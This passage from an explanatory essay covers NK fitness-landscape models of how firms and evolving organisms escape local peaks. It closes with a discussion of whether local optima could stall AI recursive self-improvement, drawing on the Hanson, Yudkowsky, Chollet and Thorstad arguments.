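| Third | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0 | 100% |

Without a map, a firm has a one in three chance of reaching the highest peak, and a map chosen at random raises that to one in two. But a firm that looks only at the second choice always ends at 111, the lower peak. Its map is accurate, since configurations with a 1 in second place do score better on average, but the highest peak has a 0 there.

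Winter, Cattani and Dorsch, in *The Value of Moderate Obsession* (2007), point out that this model generously assumes that the map's averages are objectively correct and that a firm can move to its chosen region at once, however many practices it has to change. They contrast this with NCR, a maker of mechanical cash registers. NCR bought an electronics company in 1953, apparently because its managers foresaw the shift to electronics, but it switched to electronic machines only many years later, during a competitive crisis.

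Managers who enter a new industry may not have even a crude map of it. Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin (2005), in *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds*, studied firms that borrow a map from an industry they know. Thomas Stemberg, a former supermarket executive, did this when he founded the office-supply chain Staples on the model of the toy superstore Toys "R" Us.

In their simulation, a firm makes nine detailed choices, grouped into three policies such as pricing or manufacturing. Each industry has four visible characteristics, which might include economies of scale or the cost to customers of switching suppliers. Three of these characteristics affect which strategies work, and the fourth does not. The firm looks for a familiar industry that matches the new one on the characteristics its managers consider important. It copies the policies that worked best there, fills in the details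 at random, and then climbs from that starting point.

The next table shows how much higher these firms finished than firms that started with random policies. The scores are fractions of the highest score on the landscape, and there were 15 other industries that a firm might know.

| Characteristics that managers compare | Firm knows 10% of industries | Firm knows all industries |
|---|---|---|
| All three relevant ones | 0.069 | 0.146 |
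| One relevant one | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| The irrelevant one first, then two relevant ones | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| Only the irrelevant one | 0.054 | 0.059 |

Broad experience mainly helped managers who knew which characteristics mattered. Deep experience added less. Firms whose policies came from a survey of only 1 per cent of the options in each industry still had an advantage of 0.119 with the best comparison, and surveying more than a quarter of the options added no further advantage.

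Even the irrelevant characteristic gave firms an advantage, partly because an industry chosen for a bad reason may resemble the new one by luck. But the comparison overstates the benefit of analogy, because the firms with random policies had to keep them for the whole simulation and could change only details that left the policies intact. When Gavetti and colleagues let firms abandon their original policies, those with poor analogies did much better, while those with the best analogies did equally well. An analogy is therefore safer as a starting point that firms can later abandon, because firms that held to a poor one typically finished below local searchers that could change anything.

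Enron is their example of what can go wrong. After its apparent success in trading gas and electricity, the company expected broadband capacity to develop into the same kind of market. But bandwidth did not suit the standard contracts that made energy trading efficient, and the telecom companies that dominated the market resented Enron as a newcomer.

Analogy also helps only with some kinds of interdependence. It worked best when policies strongly affected one another but the details within each policy did not, which is the setting used in the table. If the details interact strongly, a firm can copy the right policies and still get stuck on a low peak while working out the details.

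Farjoun (2008), in *Strategy Making, Novelty and Analogical Reasoning*, objects that the model takes the industry as given. In a really new industry, features such as economies of scale have not yet settled, so managers have little to match, and firms can influence how the industry develops. He describes the biotechnology company Millennium, whose managers imagined a future of personalized medicine and used acquisitions, partnerships and public speeches to bring it about. Farjoun also points out that the simulation compares analogy only with blind local search, not with careful deduction or thought experiments about possible strategies. The results therefore show that a good analogy is better than a random start, but not whether it is better than other ways of thinking.

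Winter and colleagues studied a simpler kind of guidance, a fixed belief about which direction to go in. Semiconductor firms, for instance, spent decades trying to make circuits smaller. Such a belief could reflect insight or obsession, and they argue that outsiders often cannot tell which.

Their landscape is a surface over a grid of 64 by 64 points, not an NK landscape. A computer builds it by adding waves of different lengths so that it looks like natural terrain. At each step, a firm scores each of the eight points around it by combining the gain in height with how closely the move follows the preferred direction. If the direction has enough weight, the firm will walk downhill. The table shows the average height that firms reached, on a scale where the highest point is typically about 100.

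| Weight on the preferred direction | Rugged landscape | Smooth landscape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 94 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 9 |

On rugged landscapes, firms with a weight of 0.2 stopped on low hills. Those with 0.5 crossed the gently sloping low hills but stopped at the steep high peaks. Those with 0.8 crossed the high ground and continued towards the far edge, so they did worse the longer they searched. On smooth landscapes, local search was enough, and a strong sense of direction only made firms overshoot.

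These figures come from firms whose beliefs were broadly right. All of them started near one corner, the highest ground tended to be near the middle, and in these runs the average preferred direction pointed straight at it. The belief did not have to be precise, since firms with a weight of 0.5 still reached about 82 on rugged ground when the average direction was 22.5 degrees off. The best weight can't be carried over to an NK landscape, because a cube of yes-or-no choices has no compass directions. The nearest equivalent would be a target configuration that the firm approaches one choice at a time.

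### Reorganization

A firm can also leave a peak without knowing where a higher one is, by changing who judges its decisions. Suppose two departments control different choices, and each judges a change only by the contributions of its own choices. A department may then make a change that helps itself but hurts the firm, which moves the firm off its peak.

This can happen on the three-choice landscape. A firm at 111, the lower peak, scores 0.70. One department controls the first two choices and the other controls the third. The second department can raise its own contribution from 0.5 to 0.6 by switching its choice to 0. The firm moves to 110 and its score drops to 0.63. The first department can now raise its two contributions from a total of 1.3 to 1.8 by switching the second choice to 0. This takes the firm to 100, the global peak, with a score of 0.83, where neither department wants to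 change anything. The firm gets there without either department looking more than one step ahead or knowingly accepting a loss.

Whether the firm escapes 111 depends on how the choices are divided between the departments. If one department controlled only the first choice, or only the second, and the other department controlled the remaining two, neither could gain from a single change, and the firm would stay at 111.

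Nicolaj Siggelkow and Levinthal studied this mechanism in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* (2003). They compared centralized firms, firms with permanently separate divisions, and firms that began with separate divisions and later reunited them. When interactions among choices were pervasive, the firms that reunited performed best in the long run. Conflicting changes by their divisions kept them from settling on an early, low peak. After reuniting, they could judge each change by its effect on the whole firm and climb the hill they had reached. *Escaping Real (Non-benign) Competency Traps* (2005) applied the idea to firms already stuck on local peaks, which are not competency traps in Levitt and March's sense, despite the title.

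The drawback is a period of worse performance, with no guarantee that the firm will end up better off. Divisions can also undo each other's work indefinitely. For example, a production division might contribute 0.8 if its choice matches marketing's and 0.2 if it doesn't, while marketing contributes 0.8 if the choices differ and 0.2 if they match. Whichever division is worse off will switch, which makes the other worse off, so they keep switching while the firm's average score stays at 0.5.

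Separate departments do not always help, either. They did not raise average performance in Levinthal and Posen's simulation, where the departments never reunited and most interactions were within departments.

Fewer interactions across departments also make a permanent division more attractive. If 12 yes-or-no choices fall into three groups of four that do not affect one another, each department can test all 16 combinations in its group. The firm then needs 48 tests to find the global peak, compared with 4,096 if it tests every combination of all 12 choices. Modular designs, in which choices interact strongly within groups and weakly or not at all between them, are appealing for this reason.

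Managers may not know where the groups are. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Bounded Rationality and the Search for Organizational Architecture*, asked whether people with limited understanding can discover them. Their simulated organizations make small changes within their current structure and also change the structure itself by moving functions between departments. The results depend heavily on whether the underlying problem has a hierarchy, meaning that some decisions constrain others in a definite order. Ethiraj and Levinthal also found that redesigning the structure generally adds to the benefits of small improvements, even though a new structure can make earlier learning obsolete.

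If managers draw the boundaries in the wrong places, departments keep disrupting one another while each believes it is making progress. In another 2004 paper, *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, the same two researchers compared modules that were too small with modules that were too large. Overly large modules led firms to settle early on inferior designs, but overly small ones did more damage because firms kept cycling through designs without improving. A manager who is unsure where a boundary belongs should therefore choose fewer, larger departments.

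The chemical company Du Pont had a problem of this kind after it diversified. Its manufacturing and sales departments each had to serve several quite different industries. The historian Alfred Chandler, whom Ethiraj and Levinthal quote, wrote that manufacturing staff and marketers lost contact and failed to work out product improvements as demand changed.

### Learning from other firms

Firms can also look to rivals for guidance, although Rivkin's results suggest that an imperfect copy of a tightly coupled strategy may be worth little. In *From Individual to Social Imitation*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) asked whether a community of firms can provide something better to copy. They simulated 100 firms, each with between 32 and 96 choices. Each firm improves one choice at a time and looks to other firms only when no single change helps.

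A stuck firm can copy part of the configuration of its best-performing contact, or it can draw on a catalogue of combinations of choices that at least two of the ten best firms share. Lean production and agile software development are real examples of such combinations, which consultants and professional associations have distilled from the experience of many companies. A catalogue entry can cover up to a third of a firm's choices, so adopting one can be a long jump. The firm then makes up to five single changes to fit its other practices to the new combination.

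The catalogue alone gave no advantage. Firms that adopted an entry without checking it found best solutions that scored between 0.001 lower and 0.005 higher, on a fitness scale of 0 to 1, than those of firms that blindly copied a rival. Other firms compared five entries and adopted the best one only if it would improve their own configuration. At the highest interdependence, their best solutions scored 0.022 to 0.028 higher than those of the blind copiers. This gain is modest, but blind copying itself added little to solitary search, and on the largest problems checking nearly doubled the benefit of imitation.

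Firms could get almost all of this gain without a community by checking different pieces of their best contact's configuration, which produced an advantage of 0.023 to 0.031 on problems with up to 64 choices. The community added variety, since a single rival offered only about three distinct pieces worth considering, compared with 27 to 41 in the catalogue. This variety mattered more on larger problems. Checking pieces copied directly from rivals was the best method on 31 per cent of landscapes with 32 choices, but on only 6 to 8 per cent of larger ones.

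In the main version of the model, firms evaluate candidates perfectly and at no cost. When firms' estimates correlated at only 0.5 with the true values, the advantage fell from 0.029 to 0.015, and when they had no correlation it almost disappeared. Almirall and Tucci also found that a community has to observe failures as well as successes. The ten best firms all perform well, so comparing them with one another does not show which of their shared practices cause that performance. Unless they are also compared with firms that failed, a catalogue can fill up with practices that successful firms share by coincidence.

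Rivals can also influence how a firm searches without giving it anything to copy. *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo, 2025) models firms that judge themselves by their rank among competitors. Each firm has an upper reference point that it wants to reach and a lower one that it will not go below. A firm at or above the upper point stops searching. Any other firm moves to a neighbouring configuration that would reach the upper point. If there is none, it moves to any neighbouring configuration above the lower point, even at a loss.

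A firm at 111 on the three-choice landscape could therefore move to 110 if that position's score of 0.63 is above the firm's lower reference point. From there it could find 100. The standard hill climber cannot do this because its lower reference point is always its current score.

When the lower point was very low and firms wanted to do better than at least about 40 per cent of their rivals, whole populations eventually reached the highest peaks. This modest ambition was enough because the target rose as some firms improved, which pushed others below their upper points and made them search again. Firms did worst when they aimed for the very top but would not tolerate poor results on the way.

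This success took a long time, and at first firms could perform badly while searching without risk of being replaced. Zeijen and colleagues then put 90 firms with different reference points into competition and replaced five each period, with weaker performers at greater risk. The firms most likely to survive aimed for the top quarter and would not accept falling into the bottom quarter. Very tolerant firms with modest aims came to dominate only when competition removed just one firm per period, and only after about 500 periods.

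Zeijen and colleagues use Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry phone, to illustrate a lower point set too high. After the iPhone appeared, the company added a clickable screen and an app store but was reluctant to give up its physical keyboard because it expected to lose too much. The model implies that more tolerance would have helped only if the company had also stopped trying to be the dominant phone maker. This is an interpretation of one case, and the simulation does not test it.

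### What the ways off a peak have in common

Each of these methods alters an assumption in the definition of a local peak by changing the searcher's set of neighbours, letting it accept losses, or giving it information about the rest of the landscape.

Long jumps and copying several practices together both change a firm's set of neighbours, but they also increase the number of options to test. A firm with a hundred choices has 100 neighbours if it changes one choice at a time, 5,050 if it changes up to two, and 166,750 if it changes up to three. Winter and colleagues describe an unpublished 1998 model by Rivkin in which firms pay for the ability to assess several changes together, and the payment rises with the number of changes they want to combine.

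Reference points and preferred directions make a firm tolerate temporary losses. Separate departments have the same effect, though no one intends it. So does an archive that lets an AI agent resume work from an earlier variant that was not the best. This kind of search takes time and lowers the firm's performance, so it is possible only if competitors and investors leave the firm alone for long enough.

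Maps, analogies and catalogues give a firm information about where to search. This can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs, but the firm still has to make the move, and misleading information can leave it worse off than no information would.

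## The case that the standard model overstates ruggedness

Firms need ways off a local peak only if they tend to get stuck on poor ones. Most of the simulations described so far assume that interactions among choices follow no pattern and that their effects are random. Several researchers argue that real landscapes are easier to climb than the simulated ones, or that the number of peaks is a poor measure of difficulty. Others doubt that a model of genes suits firms at all.

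### Patterns of interaction

Most management models randomly fill in the influence matrix, the table of which choices affect which. Kauffman did this for genes to "confess our total ignorance" of how they interact. *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2007) argues that this justification doesn't apply to management, because researchers have mapped the interactions in real firms and products.

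Ten maps of firms, including IKEA, Southwest Airlines and the fund company Vanguard, covered 18 to 48 activities, each of which depended on an average of 2.2 to 3.5 others (K). Eight maps of products and development projects, from a car's brakes to a jet engine, had 13 to 111 elements and values of K from 1.4 to 6.8. Vanguard's map grew from 18 activities in 1974 to 48 in 1997, but K rose only from 2.2 to 3.0. In the NK model, these values would give a correlation between the fitness of neighbouring configurations of 0.82 in 1974 and 0.92 in 1997. Real firms therefore seem far from fully interdependent, although the maps include only the links that someone noticed.

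Rivkin and Siggelkow then built landscapes with 12 choices and a fixed number of interactions, and compared ten ways of arranging those interactions. The table shows seven of the ten, and its last column gives the share of hill climbers that reached the global peak.

| Pattern | Which choices interact | Peaks at K = 2 | Peaks at K = 5 | Reached global peak at K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | A few choices affect all the others | 3.4 | 18.8 | 56% |
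| Hierarchical | High-ranked choices affect those below them | 4.9 | 64.3 | 42% |
| Random | Each choice depends on K others picked at random | 10.7 | 60.8 | 29% |
| Local | Each choice depends on those beside it in the string | 14.0 | 71.7 | 24% |
| Block-diagonal | Choices interact only within separate groups | 14.9 | 82.9 | 29% |
| Diagonal | Randomly chosen earlier choices affect later ones | 20.1 | 114.4 | 20% |
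| Dependent | A few choices depend on all the others | 129.0 | 242.0 | 3% |

The centralized pattern has few peaks because a few choices determine the best state of all the others. At K = 2, only three of the 12 choices affect any others. Once the firm sets those three, each of the remaining nine has one best state, whatever the firm does with the other eight. The three choices can be set in eight ways, so the landscape can have at most eight peaks.

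In the dependent pattern, nine contributions each depend on one choice, and together they form a smooth slope. The other three depend on several choices, and two of those three change at random whenever the firm changes any choice. These three contributions cover the slope with small bumps, which Rivkin and Siggelkow compare to the dimples on a golf ball.

The block-diagonal count follows from the formula for fully random landscapes. At K = 2, the 12 choices form four groups of three, and each group has two peaks on average. A peak of the whole landscape combines one peak from each group, so the expected number is 2⁴, or 16, close to the 14.9 in the simulation. This modular landscape has more peaks than the random one, but climbers found the global peak about equally often. A firm that knows the groups can also search each one separately, so the number of peaks is a poor measure of how hard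 a modular problem is.

Two features of the matrix explain 89 per cent of the variation in the number of peaks at K = 3. Each choice that affects no other is associated with about four fewer peaks, and each choice that no other affects with about 20 more. A manager who knows which choices affect which could use these counts to judge how widely to search. At K = 2, on a scale where the global peak scores 1, firms that considered changing two choices at once finished higher than firms that considered only single changes, by 0.023 on centralized landscapes and 0.068 on dependent ones.

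Under every pattern, more interactions produced more peaks, so the earlier results about interdependence still hold when low and high K are compared under the same pattern. The comparison can fail when the pattern changes too, since a centralized landscape with K = 5 has fewer peaks than a diagonal one with K = 2.

Real patterns can also make a landscape more rugged than random ones do. Rivkin and Siggelkow built landscapes from the maps of a car's brake system and a Kodak cartridge project. The brake landscapes had an average of 61.2 peaks, compared with 53.0 for random patterns of the same size, and the cartridge landscapes had 57.6, compared with 53.3. The random patterns produced fewer peaks even though they had slightly more interactions, but two maps are a small sample.

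### Random contributions

Rivkin and Siggelkow changed which choices interact but kept the NK model's rule that changing a choice randomly redraws every contribution it affects. Under this rule, if a shop stays open an hour later, its delivery service is as likely to go from excellent to useless as to become slightly more valuable. They themselves call this an extreme assumption.

Rahmandad (2019), in *Interdependence, complementarity, and ruggedness of performance landscapes*, replaces it with the kind of interaction effect that researchers estimate from data. With two choices, s₁ and s₂, the formula is

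Performance = c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₁₂s₁s₂

c₁ and c₂ are the effects of making each choice alone, and c₁₂ is the extra effect of making both. With more choices, the formula has a term for every group of choices that can interact. Rahmandad draws each coefficient at random from a range centered on zero. M is the maximum number of other choices that can appear with a given choice in one term, so when M = 1, only pairs can interact.

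Rahmandad's model produces far fewer peaks than the NK model. With 12 choices, raising K from 1 to 6 in the NK model increased the average number of peaks from 4.3 to 88.5, while raising M from 1 to 6 in Rahmandad's model increased it only from 3.3 to 14.9. With 14 choices and every possible interaction, the NK model had 1,092 peaks and Rahmandad's had 27.

The difference arises because a term counts only when all its choices are 1. The score of a configuration with m ones is the sum of 2^m coefficients. Changing one of the ones to 0 removes half of them and keeps the rest, so the scores of the two neighbours have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, even when every possible interaction is present. In the NK model with full interdependence, the correlation is zero.

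The same feature makes the result depend on how the modeller labels the choices. With 14 choices, the score for all ones is the sum of 16,384 coefficients, while the score for all zeros is a single coefficient. Very high and very low scores therefore cluster where most choices are 1. This may suit decisions about whether to do something, but it makes less sense for a choice between two suppliers, where either could be labelled 1. Rahmandad also found considerably fewer peaks when choices ranged from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1.

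Rahmandad warns against comparing K and M too directly, since they measure different things. With the right coefficients, the new formula can reproduce any NK landscape, but randomly drawn coefficients almost never do. The two models therefore differ in which landscapes they typically produce, and only data from real firms can show which kind is typical.

One reason to expect fewer peaks in practice is that many business choices are complementary, meaning each is worth more when the firm also makes the other. When every pair of choices was complementary in every situation, Rahmandad rarely found more than two peaks, and the number fell as N grew.

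Two peaks are still enough to trap a firm. Suppose that opening late or running its own deliveries would each cost a shop £1,000 a month, but doing both would bring in £3,000. Doing neither and doing both are then local peaks, so a shop that does neither will reject either change on its own. Complementarity helps because a shop that recognizes it knows which changes to try together.

Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argue that neither the economics of complementarity nor the NK model handles interactions that depend on a firm's other choices well. For example, two practices may strengthen each other in one firm and interfere with each other in another.

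Diminishing returns can also make peaks easier to reach. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (Pahujani and Krug, 2025) describes landscapes on which any addition is worth less the more a configuration already contains. Such a landscape can have many peaks, but a climber that has no extra 1s can add a peak's missing 1s in any order and gain at every step. If 0110 is a peak, for example, a climber can reach it this way from 0000, 0100 or 0010. A climber at 1110, 0111 or 1111 can also reach it by removing the extra 1s. However, finding the highest peak remains NP-hard, and nobody knows how many real landscapes have diminishing returns of this kind.

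### Ways round a valley

With more choices, a searcher has more directions to look for an improvement. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher thought Wright's worry about local peaks was therefore misplaced, because a configuration has to beat more neighbours to be a peak. Pahujani and Krug point out that both men were right on a fully random landscape. The chance that a given configuration is a peak, 1/(N + 1), falls towards zero as N grows, but the number of configurations grows much faster than this chance falls, so the number of peaks still rises without limit.

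Gavrilets went further than Fisher and argued that level ridges connect the peaks when there are enough dimensions. Suppose that one configuration in a hundred is good and that all the good ones score about the same. With ten choices, a good configuration has 0.1 good neighbours on average, so it is usually isolated. With a thousand choices it has ten, each of which has about ten more, and the good configurations form a network that extends across the landscape. A searcher can then travel a long way without accepting a loss.

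Østman and Adami (2013), in *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes*, doubt that this removes the problem. They counted peaks on NK landscapes with K = 8 and found that the number grew exponentially as N went from 21 to 30, with no sign that peaks were merging into ridges. But this is weak evidence about real landscapes, because the NK model draws its fitness contributions from a continuous range. Two neighbours therefore almost never have the same fitness, and level ridges can't form however large N is.

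Their other objection is that level ridges may be too rare or too long to matter. They simulated populations of 100 organisms that could reach a target by two routes. The shorter route crossed a fitness valley in two mutations, the first of which cut fitness by 30 per cent. The longer one followed a ridge with no loss. Unless mutations were very rare, the populations often crossed the valley instead of following the ridge. A population can do this because only a few of its members bear the loss. A firm that changes all at once bears the whole loss, though a chain of shops could try the harmful first step in one branch.

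Østman and Adami also found that high peaks on NK landscapes tend to lie close together, which would make it easier to move from one to the next. But *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports that peaks in three measured landscapes of bacterial gene regulation were about as far apart as randomly chosen variants.

Even without level ridges, a searcher may find an uphill detour by changing some choices and later changing them back. Pahujani and Krug give a formula that shows how common such detours are on large, fully random landscapes. If two configurations differ in half their choices and their ranks are more than 72 percentage points apart, an uphill route almost certainly connects the lower to the higher. Most configurations in the bottom 28 per cent therefore have an uphill route to almost any given peak.

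This contradicts Kauffman and Levin's estimate that a climber starting from the worst configuration can reach only a tiny fraction of the peaks. They assumed that each step uses up half the remaining improvements, but a climber that takes smaller steps has many more routes available. Most climbers will still miss the highest peak, because those that pick at random among better neighbours usually stop after a few steps.

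Detours are much harder to find when K is small, as it is on the maps of real firms. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, explain that if K stays fixed while N grows, the chance of an uphill route between distant configurations falls to zero. Suppose that two choices affect only each other, and that 00 and 11 both score higher than 01 and 10. A firm with 00 has to accept a loss to reach 11, whatever its other choices are. Larger landscapes contain more such pairs. With full interdependence, the other choices can change which of the four combinations is best, so there may be a detour.

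An NK landscape with few interactions can therefore have fewer peaks than a fully random one and still be harder to cross. Conversely, adding even a slight overall slope towards one configuration makes a fully random landscape very likely to contain an uphill route to that configuration, although many local peaks may remain. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues consider ruggedness a poor predictor of whether a searcher can reach high peaks.

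### A measured landscape with many peaks

The best-known example of a landscape that is both rugged and easy to climb comes from Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited nine DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene that can make the bacterium resistant to the antibiotic trimethoprim. Four possible letters at each of nine positions give 262,144 variants. The researchers grew the bacteria in the antibiotic and measured how well 99.7 per cent of the variants did.

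Papkou and colleagues found 514 peaks, about as many as a fully random landscape would have. Most were less fit than the natural gene, and only 74 had high fitness. Yet when they simulated a million climbs from random starting points, 76.5 per cent ended on one of those 74 peaks.

Both results can be true because a count of peaks gives each one equal weight, even though some are reachable from far more variants than others. A typical low peak had uphill routes from only 28 variants, or 0.02 per cent of the landscape, while a typical high peak had them from 69 per cent. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji, with its wide slopes, rather than the Matterhorn. The ecologist James O'Dwyer told the magazine that the highest peaks need not have been reachable from so many variants.

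One part of the gene largely explains the pattern. All the high peaks had one of two chemically similar amino acids at a particular position, and 78 per cent of the simulated climbs to these peaks began by acquiring one of them. Similar DNA sequences encode the two, so their peaks share most of their slopes. After this change, nearly all the remaining routes lead to high peaks, much as the other choices follow from the central ones in Rivkin and Siggelkow's centralized pattern.

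Schulz, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, found a similar effect in an antibody against the virus that causes COVID-19. They measured the stability of all 1,024 combinations of ten mutations. One mutation changed the effects of nearly all the others. It made the landscape more rugged but the best variant easier to reach, apparently because more of the uphill routes then led toward that variant.

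Climbers on the bacterial landscape reached high peaks because fairly direct routes were plentiful. The shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 steps, barely more than the 6.06 that a perfectly smooth landscape would require. These results give little support to the idea that extra dimensions open detours.

Measurement error may also have created some of the peaks. *How far can you go?*, a review of research on protein landscapes, warns that errors in fitness estimates make a landscape look more rugged than it is. Papkou and colleagues could not reliably detect differences below 5 per cent, and 11 per cent of neighbours differed by less than that. When they treated such neighbours as equal, climbers still reached the high peaks, though by longer routes.

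The 76.5 per cent success rate counts climbs that reached any of 74 good peaks, not just the highest. It also covers only climbs that started in the connected part of the landscape that the researchers analysed, which has 52 per cent of the variants. Nearly all the other variants do not work and have no working neighbour, so a climber starting there would have no slope to follow.

Nine positions in one gene are also a tiny sample of what evolution can change. Srivastava and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether such landscapes are common. They add that wide slopes do not guarantee reaching a high peak, because a climber with a route to one may take another route to a lower peak.

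### Firms are not genomes

In the standard NK model, the best configuration exists from the start, is the same for every firm, and never changes. Real managers can alter what customers want and what a technology can do, and their rivals respond. Rahmandad simulated innovations that changed parts of the landscape and kept those that improved performance. Over time, the choices became more complementary and the number of peaks fell, sometimes to one. The number of peaks also fell on NK landscapes, but more slowly. A model with a fixed landscape may therefore exaggerate how long a firm stays stuck on a local peak.

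Defenders of the model can answer that it is easy to extend. Xie and Zhang changed the landscape halfway through a simulation, and Bisilkas made a form less valuable when rivals adopted similar ones. But if such changes affect the results, they also give us reason to doubt the unmodified model's results for markets where firms shape demand or react to one another. Most of these extensions have not become part of the standard model.

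The model also reduces performance to a single score, while a firm may care about profit, growth and survival. A change that lowers one can raise another, so a firm that seems stuck on a peak may still have a way off it. A single score can mislead even in biology. Pahujani and Krug describe a study of the 15 mutations that separate the spike protein of the original COVID-19 virus from that of an Omicron variant. The mutations can occur in about 1.3 trillion different orders, and every order included a step that weakened the protein's binding to human cells. The virus still acquired all 15, probably because they helped it evade the immune system, which the binding score did not measure.

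Yes-or-no choices also represent quantities badly, as Valente (2008) points out in *Pseudo-NK*. If a modeller writes a price in pounds as a five-digit binary number, 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so raising the price by one pound means changing all five digits. The model treats this small adjustment as the longest possible jump. Valente proposes a version that, unlike the standard model, lets choices take any value and interactions be weak or strong.

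Continuous choices may also make firms more likely to end up on the same peak. In Rahmandad's simulations of landscapes with four peaks, the results for yes-or-no choices in the NK model correspond to shares such as 43, 28, 18 and 11 per cent of firms, while those for continuous choices with the new formula correspond to shares such as 75, 19, 5 and 1 per cent. Although both cases have the same number of peaks, most firms in the second do not get stuck on the smaller ones.

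The model can be defended even if it does not match any particular firm. *Effective Search in Rugged Performance Landscapes (2018)*, a review of this research, argues that developing a strategy, product or business model means making many interdependent choices, and that managers with limited rationality face a problem much like finding a high peak. Valente criticizes the model but says it lets researchers vary the difficulty of the problem and the skill of the searcher separately. Researchers may then be able to learn from a simple searcher on a simple landscape how a more capable one would do on a harder problem, if the balance between skill and difficulty is similar.

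This defence works better for general comparisons than for advice to a single firm. Researchers usually average results over hundreds or thousands of landscapes, but a manager faces only one. On the three-choice landscape, for instance, one-choice maps helped firms on average, but a firm with the wrong map never reached the global peak.

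## The arguments over local optima in AI self-improvement

Like a firm, an AI system that improves AI systems faces many interdependent choices, and it may search the same way, by testing small changes and keeping those that help. If so, its progress could stop at a local peak. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a different outcome. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the broader term "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI builds better AI, even if the gains quickly die out, so a process that stalls at a local peak would also count.

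### An AI system as a configuration

Developers can change an AI system at several levels, each with its own landscape.

| What changes | Configuration | One step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that a neural network learns | A training update that shifts most weights slightly | Error on the training data |
| Training settings | The data mixture, learning rate and so on | Changing one setting and training again | Test results of the trained model |
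| Architecture | The types, sizes and connections of the network's parts | Replacing one part and training again | Test results of the trained model |
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools and code around a model | Editing one prompt or function | Share of test tasks that the agent completes |

The NK model fits the scaffold best and the weights worst. Weights vary continuously, and training calculates how to change all of them at once instead of testing neighbours one by one. The levels also affect one another, so an agent whose scaffold can't be improved by any single edit is on a local peak only while its weights stay the same. A new model may respond differently to the same prompts.

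In the standard NK model, a climber searches the same way at every fitness level, but a self-improving AI may become a better searcher as its score rises. Whether it does depends on what the score measures. An agent that gets better at fixing software may also get better at editing its own scaffold, while an image generator that makes better images gains no such ability.

### The four premises of a stall

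An argument that local peaks will prevent an intelligence explosion needs four premises:

1. Design choices interact strongly, so the landscape has many local peaks.
2. The search is incremental, which means that the system tests small changes and rejects those that lower its score.
3. The landscape stays fixed, so that new hardware, data or kinds of architecture do not open a way off the peak.
4. The peaks within reach are too low for an explosion.

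Experiments on AI systems can test the first three premises. Testing the fourth also requires a way to translate a score into a level of capability. Most published arguments for a stall do not use all four premises, and many do not involve local peaks.

### Why sceptics expect a stall

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI self-improvement in 2008. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) roughly summarizes Hanson's view as being that a single AI would contribute little compared with the whole world economy, though he adds that Hanson had not confirmed this summary. On that view, growth speeds up gradually as many AI systems join the economy. The disagreement is mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest, and it does not involve ruggedness.

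In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of an interdependent system makes another part the bottleneck. His example is science, which produces better instruments and computers that speed up further research. He says that science nevertheless consumes exponentially more resources while its output grows only linearly.

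A bottleneck differs from a local peak because the first step past it need not make things worse. Suppose a laboratory's researchers can design ten experiments a week and its computers can run ten. Doubling either capacity alone leaves the output at ten, while doubling both raises it to 20. If the extra capacity is free, the laboratory can double one and then the other without losing anything along the way. On an NK peak, the first change would lower the score. Chollet's argument therefore supports the first premise only in part, because interdependent parts can slow a search without trapping it.

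The philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, none of which is ruggedness. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that:

- an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence;
- good ideas become harder to find;
- a single bottleneck can slow the whole process;
- physical limits constrain growth;
- intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

He points out that if developers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but the rest remains a bottleneck, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. He also suggests that new ideas get harder to find, comparing research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

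Ideas become harder to find even at K = 0, where there is only one peak and every climber reaches it. With 100 choices, a random change helps about half the time at the start, but only one time in 20 when five choices are still wrong. Falling research productivity is therefore evidence that progress will slow, but not that local peaks are the cause.

Other sceptics argue that extra AI researchers would achieve little without extra computing power, because someone eventually has to test their ideas in large experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe this view in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In Schlak's Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang says that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results, so a self-improvement loop might stop after its first round. An NK climber doesn't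 have this problem because it is given the exact score of every neighbour.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) comes closest to the second and third premises. It calls deep learning "gradient-based and myopic" and says that training takes place on a fixed landscape defined by human-chosen objectives and data. It adds that even when developers use evolutionary methods, people define the possible changes and the measure of success. But the landscape is fixed only within a training run. Between runs, developers change the data, the objective and the architecture, and AI systems can take over some of this work. Schlak reports that AI systems have already improved pieces of code that control how quickly a model trains.

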